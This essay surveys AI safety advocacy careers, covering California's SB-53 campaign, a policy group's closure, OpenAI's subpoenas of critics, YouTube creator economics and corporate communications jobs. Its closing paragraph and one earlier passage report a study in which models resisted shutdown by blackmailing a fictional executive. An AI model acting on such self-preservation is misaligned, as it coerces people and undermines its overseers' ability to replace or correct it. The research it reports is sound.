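In California, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill by helping to write it and campaigning for it, while a legislator carries it as its author. A 2024 press release from Senator Scott Wiener lists the sponsors of the earlier bill, SB-1047, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode. Their lobbyists and allies got the bill through the legislature. But 165 companies and organisations registered opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom then asked a panel of experts to suggest another approach.

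The sponsors did not wait for the panel, and in January 2025 Wiener introduced a limited placeholder bill that could move through the legislature while the main text was undecided. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* describes an early version that protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Secure AI Project had joined Encode and Economic Security California Action as a sponsor. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0. At this stage, the drafters' main achievement was having a live bill ready for the panel's advice, and coalition staff could use the bill to keep the previous year's allies together.

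The panel published its final report in June, recommending more transparency. On 9 July Wiener announced amendments based on the report. Encode's press release that day said the amendments would write the panel's recommendations into law, and used the panel's phrase "trust but verify". This was sensible press work, because Newsom was the person who mattered most, and he would have found it awkward to reject the advice of a panel he had appointed.

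Lobbyists and lawyers did much of the work on SB-53 over the summer. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that opponents were making their case mostly in Wiener's office instead of in newspaper articles. They said the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a confusing mixture of state laws. In a letter to Newsom on 11 August, OpenAI asked him to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thought this could exempt OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main duties. An advocate answering such a letter has to work out what the proposal would do and explain it to the governor's staff before they agree to it.

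In late August the Assembly's appropriations committee, which decides in private which bills go forward, advanced SB-53 with an amendment that weakened it. Many more changes followed on 5 September, a week before the vote. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the revised bill, lists what supporters of the bill had given up since the summer.

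| Subject | Summer version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue at which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees in certain safety roles |
| Theft of a model's weights | Companies must report it | They must report it only if someone dies or is hurt |
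| Risks from models used inside the company | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for the state |

One change made the bill stricter. The summer version defined a catastrophe as harm to more than 100 people. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked in a hearing why the number was so high, and the final version lowered it to 50.

Wiener's spokesman told the Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the talks. Anthropic, which supported the bill, gave technical help. When the paper asked who had made individual edits and why, Wiener's staff said they couldn't answer. Outsiders therefore don't know which advocates agreed to drop the audits, or what they got in return.

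The concession on stolen weights shows how uncomfortable the drafter's position can be. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and someone who steals them can train away the model's safeguards. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project explained this danger to the Public Press, yet the bill the group was sponsoring no longer required companies to report a theft that had not yet hurt anyone. Woodside argued that mandatory disclosure produces evidence that legislators can use to write later rules. That is a reasonable defence of a weak law, but it is less persuasive for thefts that go unreported.

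The Senate gave the bill final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8. It still needed Governor Newsom's signature, so coalition and press staff gathered endorsements. Senator Scott Wiener published statements from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as good for business as well as safety. In *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), Economic Security California Action shared the credit with Wiener, Encode and a partner it misnamed the "Safe AI Project".

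Grassroots organising is harder to find in this record than the other four functions, because the published documents list sponsors and endorsers but not the number of phone calls. Volunteers were more visible in the fight over the federal moratorium.

Campaign work continued after the bill became law. In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB-53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety plan required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards applied only to models able to act on their own over long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. It also admits that it has no definitive test for it. Calvin publicly rejected OpenAI's reading. A press officer or lawyer needs to have read the company's plan closely to take on a dispute like this. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,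 2026) reported that by August OpenAI itself wanted California to add rules to the law, which would give the drafters more work.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. It wanted Congress to require outside audits of the most advanced models and to let a new government office block a model if its audit was inadequate. By January 2025 it had ten staff. Five months later it stopped most of its work for lack of money and laid off most of its employees. It estimated that restarting would cost $150,000 a month for at least six months.

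Its executive director blamed a sudden loss of support from funders. In 2024 several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. Recruiting an employee took about 80 hours of work, while raising the money for that person's salary took about one hour, so the group hired as quickly as it could find people. The next year its income fell by more than half. Large funders turned it down without giving specific criticisms. They said other projects looked more promising, politics no longer seemed effective, or third parties had advised against a grant. By May 2025 the group had about $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month.

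A former employee put more of the blame on the group itself. They had at first thought funders were against advocacy in general, but changed their mind after talking to people who knew the funders. The worst mistake was probably hiring too quickly, which left people in jobs that didn't suit them and the team short of technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. The employee still thought funders demanded too much of advocacy groups before supporting them.

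These two accounts are compatible. Money was so easy to raise in 2024 that a young organisation could grow faster than its managers could handle, and donors would have heard about the results by the time it needed more money. The director argued that the group couldn't operate with a smaller team because it already had only two lobbyists for all 535 members of Congress. But it had averaged about six full-time staff over its life. A team that size would have cost roughly $900,000 a year, which might have been easier to raise after a bad year but would still have required large donors.

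The director's public appeal for donations got mixed replies. One reader warned that large funders know more than small donors and rarely publish their criticisms, so a group that all of them have refused is risky to fund. Someone who had worked with the Center, and had no financial stake in it, called its staff highly competent and said they were changing opinions in Washington. One donor gave $10,000, which covered about two days' costs. Another was unwilling to give alone, because relationships with congressional offices take years to produce results and a donation would be largely wasted if the group closed anyway.

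That last concern applies to employees too. A lobbyist's contacts may be useful in the next job, but the layoffs at the Center for AI Policy removed most of the people following up its unfinished work on defence and spending bills. Afterwards the Center kept a volunteer network and offered free comments on draft legislation. Jakub Kraus, who worked on its communications team, later became a Tarbell fellow at Lawfare.

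### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company in a lawsuit can also send campaigners a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, even if they are not part of the case. Recipients can object or ask a judge to narrow the demand, but they can't safely ignore it and will usually need a lawyer.

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Calvin at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode and, around that time, at least six other nonprofits that had criticised the company, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Calvin said OpenAI had asked for all his private communications about SB-53, which was still before the legislature. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, received a demand at home in Oklahoma. He said it amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner and former employee the group had talked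 to about OpenAI's restructuring.

OpenAI said it wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that an OpenAI lawyer described the aim as exposing conflicts of interest. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the brief and funding that Encode had not fully disclosed raised legitimate questions. The Decoder also reported that Kwon told critics that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure, that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, and that it had not opposed SB-53 but had only asked for it to match other standards.

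Encode's brief gave OpenAI a plausible reason to ask about Musk, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill. Johnston said The Midas Project would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk's money, which both groups deny receiving. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". None of this proves Calvin's allegation that OpenAI meant to intimidate people, but a broad demand can frighten a three-person organisation whatever the motive.

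Such a demand threatens the trust that government affairs work depends on. A congressional aide who speaks to an advocate in confidence doesn't expect a company's lawyers to read the advocate's notes. Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying Musk did not fund it. Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not replied.

Calvin, a lawyer, kept quiet about the demand for SB-53 messages for weeks, until Newsom had signed the bill. He wanted the news to be about the bill, and publicising a fight between Encode and OpenAI might have hurt the campaign.

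Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that, according to Johnston, insurance brokers refused to cover The Midas Project after news of the subpoena spread. Without insurance, a small nonprofit has to pay for any lawsuit out of its own reserves. An applicant can reasonably ask whether the employer is insured and whether it would pay for a lawyer if a subpoena named an employee personally. It's also safer to keep campaign work off personal phones and accounts, since a demand for work messages may otherwise extend to private ones.

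### Volunteering, turnover and burnout

Campaigning has no equivalent of the Tarbell Fellowship, and most AI safety advocates have at least ten years' experience, according to the Center's former employee. Volunteering is one way for people with less experience to start. 80,000 Hours suggests phoning voters, knocking on doors or helping with a group's administration while keeping a paid job. PauseAI's American branch has more than 15 local groups, whose members run information sessions, learn how to contact officials and lobby in their own districts. A volunteer who organises a meeting with a local representative has done some of a lobbyist's work and can describe it at an interview.

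Some people have gone further without a conventional background. Sneha Revanur started Encode in 2020, aged 15, and was still at university when SB-53 became law. Four volunteers founded the Center, which was soon holding meetings across Congress. But founders don't need anyone to hire them, and an established employer with one vacancy will probably prefer a former legislative aide to a good volunteer. Someone who can afford it may do better to spend a year in a legislator's office first, and 80,000 Hours says that moving from government into advocacy is usually easier than moving back.

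The only evidence on burnout is a few individual accounts. Calvin called the subpoena episode the "most stressful period of my professional life", and another Encode executive said it was terrifying to have such a large company come after them. Most of the Center's original volunteers left soon after it first hired professionals, and by May 2025 its director was encouraging staff to look for other jobs. Those departures had more to do with reorganisation and money than with exhaustion. A more ordinary strain is seeing bills fail. Legislatures have many chances to kill a bill, and staff may work on one for two years before a governor vetoes it.

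## Independent video makers, podcasters and newsletter writers

People can explain AI risk on YouTube, in a podcast or in a newsletter without being hired by anyone, but making a living from it is harder. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) collected the costs and audiences of about ten AI safety channels and found that most lost money and relied on donations. Both are involved in Manifund's grantmaking, so they had a practical reason to find out which creators were worth funding.

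### How creators earn money

Advertising pays little per view. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel AI Species, told Abramovitch and Chen that ads on long videos bring in roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views. His 10-minute video earned about $4 per thousand and a 40-minute one about $7, because YouTube shows more ads during longer videos. At those rates, a creator would need about 9 million to 15 million views a year to match the median American reporter's annual pay of $60,280, before paying an editor. Views of short clips earn a tenth to a hundredth as much.

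Sponsors usually pay five to ten times the advertising rate, by Spartz's estimate, so a long video with a million views might bring in $30,000 to $70,000. Podcasters can charge more per view than video makers. Nathan Labenz's interview podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, took in about $500,000 over two years from sponsors and YouTube. It spent about half of that on production and paid the rest to Labenz, about $125,000 a year. But sponsors normally agree a price before an episode comes out, so a new channel can't count on earning these rates from a surprise hit.

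Subscriptions suit creators with a small, loyal audience. A newsletter with 1,000 subscribers at $10 a month earns $108,000 a year after Substack's cut. At Spartz's advertising rates, a video maker would need 15 million to 27 million views to earn as much. But if only 3% of readers pay, the newsletter needs about 33,000 readers to get 1,000 subscribers, more than five times as many readers as Transformer had in September 2025. Video makers can sell subscriptions too, as the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder does on the membership site Patreon.

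Grants often support a creator for years. Robert Miles, whose name came up first whenever Abramovitch asked people about AI safety YouTubers, paid for his early videos himself. He began asking for money in about 2018 and remembers getting around $40,000 for a year. When he used an AI research tool to add up his grants, the total came to about $300,000, less than he had expected. That averages about $43,000 a year over the seven years to 2025, and some of it paid for projects other than videos. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed, was one of his funders.

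Michaël Trazzi, who interviews researchers and posts clips on TikTok, had a Manifund grant of $2,000 a week, equivalent to $104,000 a year. But by September 2025 he had done only four weeks of funded work, after about nine weeks without pay. By contrast, Rational Animations, which makes animated films, had received and spent about $4.4 million in grants, more than all the other channels in the study had spent combined.

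In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for newsletters, podcasts and YouTube videos. Podcasters working with a news organisation can also apply for a newsroom grant, as the "Machine Gods" team did. Prizes are a less predictable source of money. Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* won $20,000 and had about 507,000 views by September 2025.

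The last source of income is a salary, which 80,000 Hours pays the presenter and producer of AI in Context whether or not a video succeeds. The channel also needs scriptwriters, editors, graphic artists and camera crew, many of them freelance, so people who dislike appearing on screen can work in this field.

| Creator | Format | Published figures | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Cognitive Revolution | Interview podcast | About $500,000 in revenue over two years | Sponsors and ads |
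| AI Species | Long YouTube videos | $100,000 in production costs, plus a year's work valued at $100,000 | Spartz's own money at first, then ads and sponsors |
| Robert Miles | YouTube explainers | About $300,000 in grants since about 2018 | Grants |
| Michaël Trazzi | Clips and interviews | $2,000 a week while funded | Grants |
| Rational Animations | Animated films | About $4.4 million in total | Grants |
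| AI in Context | Long, cinematic videos | About $160,000 and $174,000 for its first two videos | 80,000 Hours' budget |

These channels all survived long enough to appear in a study. One reader pointed out to Abramovitch and Chen that a fair estimate of what this kind of work achieves would include channels that started and then failed. A beginner looking at these incomes should also allow for the failed channels.

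### The quality-adjusted viewer minute

Abramovitch and Chen wanted a way of comparing creators with each other, and eventually with research or lobbying. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute, a minute of watched video weighted by three estimates:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience, which is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world and rises with a viewer's influence, wealth or ability to help. Most channels should score between 1 and 10. Qf is fidelity, or how well the video gets an important idea across. The average Robert Miles video scores 1, and another video scores 0.5 if someone would trade two minutes of it for one minute of a Miles video. Qm is how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the exact opposite.

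Dividing the total by cost gives a figure per dollar. Cost includes the creator's time at a market salary, even if that time was unpaid, and Abramovitch subtracts any income from ads and sponsors.

For Miles's channel, for example, Abramovitch first estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes, assuming that they saw a third of each video on average. He put the cost at $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years, which gives 31.6 minutes per dollar. He set Qa at 12 because several people had told him they entered the field through Miles's videos, and Qf is 1 by definition. For a donor who agrees fully with Miles, Qm is also 1, and the result is 31.6 × 12, or about 379 per dollar.

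Miles then supplied better data. His own channel had 46.4 million viewer minutes, and he estimated another 97.3 million for his appearances on Computerphile, a larger channel about computing. He also thought the cost was far too high. The table keeps all three weights the same and changes only the data.

| Data used | Viewer minutes | Cost | Result per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 379 |
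| Miles's figures for his own channel | 46.4 million | $1 million | 557 |
| The same, plus Computerphile | 143.7 million | $1 million | 1,724 |
| The same, counting only his grants as the cost | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 5,747 |

The last figure is too generous because it leaves out the years when Miles worked without a grant, which Chen said the $1 million was meant to cover, and whatever Computerphile spent on its videos. The second row is the easiest to defend, but a funder who accepted every weight could still have rated the same person anywhere from good to extraordinary.

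The study's main finding was that good channels produce about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting an existing video on YouTube would buy about 8. These two figures are not adjusted for quality, so the comparison overstates the channels' advantage. Mox, a workspace that planned a fellowship for creators, used an unadjusted figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar, which is still more than ten times what either alternative would buy.

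Creators who earned their own income scored best, along with well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and short clips scored worse. The Cognitive Revolution is a long podcast, but its revenue reduced its cost from an estimated $750,000 to $250,000, which tripled its score. Another $250,000 in revenue would have reduced the cost to zero and left the score undefined. Abramovitch acknowledged that this channel was a difficult case for the method. The result is still sensible for a donor, since a podcast that pays for itself doesn't need a grant.

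### Criticism of the measure

Creators complained most about the weights. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's TikTok clips a combined weight of 0.1 and his YouTube channel 0.2, compared with 12 for Miles. Trazzi replied that one of his most popular YouTube videos was an interview with Miles, and that The Cognitive Revolution, with a weight 12 times his, had republished one of his interviews. His own estimates were 1.0 for TikTok and 2.7 for YouTube. He had originally given the clips a fidelity of 0.9, but revised his estimates after the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda doubted that anyone scrolling through TikTok absorbs that much.

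Abramovitch answered that people should copy the spreadsheet and enter their own weights. He defended Miles's score by saying that he had asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, and everyone had named Miles first. That is good evidence of Miles's standing inside the movement, but poor evidence of how much other viewers matter. Trazzi suggested a simpler explanation, that Miles was the earliest and shows his face.

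The two also disagreed about data. Trazzi said that correcting the figures for his viewing time and cost would raise his TikTok score from 18 to 389 per dollar, before any change to the weights. Abramovitch rejected the lower cost because it left out Trazzi's unpaid weeks. His reasoning makes sense for a donor, since few people work unpaid indefinitely, and he applied it to everyone.

Bought views are another weak point. Some podcasts pay YouTube to promote their episodes, and Trazzi suspected this wherever an episode had 20,000 views and only 50 likes. Abramovitch replied that the cost already includes advertising, so promotion gives a channel no unfair advantage. This doesn't account for differences in the value of the audience, however. Nanda would have been "pretty shocked" if people who were shown an episode through advertising were as valuable as those who chose it. Chen agreed and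 said the question was how much to adjust for this. The formula could do so if bought and chosen views had separate audience scores, but the study gave each channel only one.

The most serious objection is that people can watch a video without doing anything about AI risk. One reader compared counting viewer minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Others doubted that a viewer's hundredth minute is worth as much as the first. When Michael Dickens ranked the same channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, while AI in Context had 36, Miles had 7 and Rational Animations had 5.

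Abramovitch defended minutes as a rough proxy for engagement and asked when anybody had last acted because of a one-minute video. He thought the value of extra minutes falls only slightly. But he also said he might prefer 100 million people watching for two minutes to 4 million watching for an hour, even though the second produces 40 million more viewer minutes. That preference would give long videos less weight than his formula does.

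Some creators can count actions directly. The YouTube channel Siliconversations made a video urging viewers to email their representatives through a tool built by the campaign group ControlAI. According to Trazzi, about 80,000 views led to 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. A ControlAI collaboration with the much larger Rational Animations produced fewer emails. Siliconversations had devoted the whole video to the request, so a creator who wants action probably has to ask for it repeatedly. One person can send several emails, however, and nobody has shown what the representatives did with them. (A later section covers experiments on whether such videos change people's minds.)

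### AI in Context's first two videos

80,000 Hours published its own account of AI in Context in December 2025, after two long videos. The first dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong. The second was about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

| | *AI 2027* | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | About $50,000 | About $64,000 |
| Staff time | About 450 hours | About 450 hours |
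| Total cost | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The team had expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. It attributes the video's success to the topic, the cinematic look, the presenter Aric Floyd, and constant testing of titles and thumbnails after release. 80,000 Hours also promoted the video in a newsletter with 500,000 recipients, which is help few independents could get. The YouTube star Hank Green warmly recommended the second video, but the team could not detect any effect in its viewing figures.

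An independent creator could not easily have paid for either video, and the first was a good investment only for an organisation that could afford to lose the money. At Spartz's rate of $7 per thousand views, its ads would earn about $62,000, well under half its cost. A sponsor paying $70 per thousand views would have contributed $3,500 for the 50,000 views the team hoped for.

Each video took between 9 and 11 weeks. The script was the slowest part, at three to four weeks, and the team revised both scripts until the last minute, which led to reshoots. Filming took about three days. A round of editing could involve more than 200 comments. As a result, 80,000 Hours was looking for more scriptwriters, so a writer who can turn a technical paper into a story may have a better chance of a job there than a presenter.

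80,000 Hours says it has little information about who watches or whether they do anything differently, and that it hadn't decided what it wanted viewers to do. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and one three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. On the lowest estimate, the equivalent of one reading hour costs $33 for the first video and $117 for the second. It says that even this compares well with other programmes it considers worthwhile. But the top of its range is 100 times the bottom, so the range could be used to justify almost any budget, and the comparison is only useful if reading the website achieves something.

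The comments under the videos give some evidence of how viewers received them, though viewers who post comments are not typical. Some found *AI 2027* too speculative or alarmist. About as many commenters complained that the second video was too soft on Musk as complained that it was too hard on him, which the team took as a good sign.

### Fellowships for creators

The Frame Fellowship trains people who already know how to make videos. It lasts eight weeks and requires fellows to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, including job losses as well as catastrophe. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described the closing event of one class in Berkeley in spring 2026. The class had about a dozen fellows, including former climate campaigners and someone who used to make videos about romance novels. Most were new to the vocabulary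 of AI safety.

Independent creators can reach audiences that existing channels don't. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, said that about 70% of her viewers are women, many of them in Africa, Britain or the African diaspora. She talks about AI mainly in relation to work. It may cost a funder less to teach someone like Oganah about AI than to teach an AI researcher to attract that audience.

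At the same event, Spartz explained how to get views. His video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment had flopped, so he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from further down the paper, and it reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but the new title didn't show that the scenario was invented. Creators who depend on views will be tempted to make similar changes to almost every title, and they have no editor to object.

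Mox planned a longer program in which 20 fellows would work full-time and in person for three months on a stipend. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* instead funds creators who already have a following or have a strong idea for reaching a new audience. It had funded 30 projects by spring 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Spending that much for a year on 30 projects would give each an average of $40,000, which would pay for a series of videos but wouldn't support a creator for a whole career.

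A French proposal, described in Manifund's *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, would cost much less. It would give established creators scientific advice and introductions to experts, and let the creators choose their own tone and approach. They would not be paid, so viewers would have less reason to doubt their independence. In another proposal, *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program*, Singh (2025) hoped to work with more than 100 technology creators, each with 10,000 to 100,000 followers. Six days before the deadline, nobody had pledged any of the $10,000 the project needed to start.

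### Paid collaborations

Campaign groups pay creators because building an audience takes years. ControlAI told The Philadelphia Inquirer that all the videos on its YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. At Spartz's rates, a sponsor would pay between $54,000 and $126,000 for an episode as popular as SciShow's.

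The Future of Life Institute also recruits people who aren't established creators. According to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary on who profits from anxiety about AI, the institute launched a campaign called Protect What's Human in February 2026 with a budget of up to $8 million. A public relations firm, People First, looks for builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, and doesn't require a minimum number of followers. Participants make a post within a set framework, revise it if asked, publish it and are paid within 10 to 15 working days. Creators receive only part of the budget, since much of it goes to television, streaming and social media advertising.

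The AI industry's allies also offer to pay creators. Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future. The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026) reproduces parts of an investigation by Taylor Lorenz for WIRED, which found that marketing agencies were offering creators deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. A staff member at one agency said the client wanted creators to mention China and why beating it mattered. In the sample script, the speaker worries that China might take their children's data and American jobs, and ends with "I'm Team USA!!!"

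The campaign began with left-leaning women who post about family life, and then looked for male lifestyle influencers and political commentators. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, calls the operation deceptive, but the most useful details come from WIRED, whose reporter was invited to take part.

The offer is hard for a small creator to refuse. If short clips earn a tenth to a hundredth as much as long videos, $5,000 is more than the advertising income from five million views of short clips.

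In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* described a larger operation, in which a marketing company, Urban Legend, had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote articles about AI. The investigator, Philip Dowdell, found that the shortened links in their posts passed through a tracking address associated with the company. At least two dozen campaigns concerned AI. Most attacked AI companies as "woke", defended chip sales to China or opposed regulation, though three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI. Most of the posts showed no sign of payment, but one disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI.

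The links are strong evidence that Urban Legend tracked the posts, but weaker evidence that it paid for any particular one, because under its published terms creators earn money only when followers click or sign up. Model Republic also has ties to the campaign group The Midas Project, and it was looking for evidence of industry money. A similar search of posts that warn about AI might also find undisclosed payments.

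Companies can also win creators' goodwill without paying for a post. In August 2026, critics attacked influencers for attending a luxury OpenAI retreat, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Criticised for Attending OpenAI Luxury Retreat Amid AI Job Threat Concerns* (2026). The critics said AI threatened creative jobs, while attendees called the retreat a chance to learn.

### What creators have to disclose

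In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising. A creator who endorses a product must disclose any connection with the seller that viewers wouldn't expect and that might affect how much they trust the endorsement. Free products and trips count as connections, as does money. The disclosure must be easy to see and understand. For a video, it normally has to be in the video itself, because many people never open the description. Advertisers and agencies can be liable too. YouTube separately requires creators to tick a box when a video contains paid promotion, and then shows viewers a label.

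These rules work less well for opinions. The FTC regulates commerce and has limited power over genuine nonprofits, so its rules may not cover a paid message about China or human extinction that sells nothing. Federal election law requires "paid for by" notices on many candidate ads, but it has no clear rule for creators who take money to post on their own accounts, and it mostly wouldn't cover a post that names no candidate. California requires creators to disclose when a political committee pays them to support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure, but that requirement doesn't cover most posts about AI policy.

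Two parenting influencers in the Build American AI campaign, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, labelled their posts as ads without saying who had paid. Viewers of a video about keeping America ahead in AI need to know who paid for it, which isn't obvious the way it is in an ad for shoes. A creator who wants to keep viewers' trust should say aloud who paid, whether or not the law requires it. If an agency won't identify its client, the creator can't do this and has good reason to turn the money down.

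### Hossenfelder's refusal

On 5 September 2026, Sabine Hossenfelder published a video about being offered money to warn that AI would kill people. According to Huxiu, a lobbying firm that would not name its client offered her a high fee to use a script it had already written. The script specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look, and left little room for changes. She refused. She also said that people were paying for optimistic messages about AI, and that most such deals stay secret.

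It isn't clear who was behind the offer. 4 gravitons' *Everybody Who Isn’t ”Viewers Like You”* (2026), a physicist's response to the video, attributes it to philanthropists from effective altruism, while Huxiu describes a firm that kept its client secret. Both accounts could be true if the firm was working for such a donor, but nobody can check this without the client's name. The story is believable, since Build American AI also supplied wording, but it doesn't show how common such offers are among groups that warn about AI.

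The more interesting disagreement is over whether the offer was improper. The physicist argues that such an offer would have been normal for a different kind of creator. American children's television has long accepted grants from government agencies and foundations that want children to learn about particular subjects. Viewers don't mind, because the presenters are teaching things that are already known. Hossenfelder's audience follows her for her own judgement of disputed claims, which they would no longer get if a grant required her to reach a particular verdict.

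That distinction is useful, but AI risk doesn't fall entirely on the educational side. A teacher can explain how a safety test works no matter who is paying. But people dispute whether AI is likely to wipe out humanity, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims that the whole species is in imminent danger. A sponsored video that moves from safety tests to extinction changes from a lesson into an argument, and viewers may not notice the change.

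Sponsorship is easier to defend when the sponsor doesn't dictate the script. Green accepted ControlAI's sponsorship for SciShow but told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. He also pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with people on several sides, including critics of AI hype. A sponsor that tolerates such disagreement gets a large audience and a credible presenter. Creators can ask for a contract that gives them the right to disagree with the sponsor and the final say over the script.

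Even so, some viewers will hold the association against them. The blog fromjason.xyz attacked Green for an hour-long video promoting a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and for allegedly echoing AI executives' talking points in a second video. It described such warnings as a strategy to put AI in the hands of a few billionaires. Green says his interview with one of the book's authors had no sponsor, but having taken ControlAI's money elsewhere makes it harder to convince people who already distrust the movement.

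## Communications and science writing inside safety organisations and AI companies

Unlike independent creators, who can turn down a sponsor's script, communicators at a research group or an AI company write for an employer who decides what gets published. In exchange, they get a regular salary, which at an AI company can be several times a reporter's, and they learn about results before the public does.

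### The jobs and what they pay

Press officers do much the same work here as at a campaign group. Anthropic also expects its product communicators to prepare colleagues for interviews and build relationships with newsletter writers, podcasters and video creators. Research communicators do similar work for scientific papers. Editors find stories inside the organisation and make them readable. One writing job on Anthropic's editorial team involves talking to outside scientists about how they use AI. Policy communicators explain their employer's position on laws and regulation. The first communicator OpenAI hired in Washington, Liz Bourgeois, had worked for the US Treasury and Meta, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

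As OpenAI's head of communications, Hannah Wong had responsibilities that included media relations, internal communications, events, brand design and social media (Axios' *OpenAI comms chief Hannah Wong to depart the company*, 2025). Under her, the team grew from about eight people to more than 50 (TechRadar's *OpenAI's communication chief steps down*). When she left, her temporary replacement reported to the chief marketing officer. In a department like that, a research communicator works beside people whose job is to sell the product. Anthropic has advertised for someone to write blog posts, op-eds and executives' talks, and said the writer's stories should "drive adoption of Claude".

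Anthropic offers $255,000 a year for a *Communications Manager, Research* with at least eight years in communications. The work includes launching papers on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), and getting to know science reporters. Familiarity with AI safety helps but isn't essential, so someone who has spent ten years explaining physics or medicine could apply. The Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's dangers and its effects on society and the economy, offers $255,000 to $320,000 for a communications lead with at least ten years' experience. Much of that job is supporting one executive, Jack Clark, by preparing him for interviews, finding him speaking engagements and building his "personal brand platform".

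The lower of these salaries is about twice the estimated average at the Center for AI Policy (see the section on campaigning) and more than four times the median for American reporters. Company staff often receive shares as well.

Small organisations tend to combine communications with other work. The evaluation group METR advertised for a director of operations to oversee legal, finance and recruiting staff, and listed research communications as an optional duty. In another advertisement, METR hoped for technical staff who could also help write up evaluation results. A researcher who writes well may therefore have a better chance there than a publicist. By contrast, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* has listed a remote job at a campaigning nonprofit in which one communications specialist would run social media, respond quickly to news, help with video scripts and build relationships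 with reporters.

Press officers at AISI, the UK government's testing institute, are civil servants. They earn the government salary for their grade, which is far below what Anthropic pays, and must stay politically impartial. Applicants normally have to give evidence of specified skills and pass security checks.

### How a result reaches the public

The Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail shows how a result can change when it is reported outside the company. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies a role in a fictional firm. Each model learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use.

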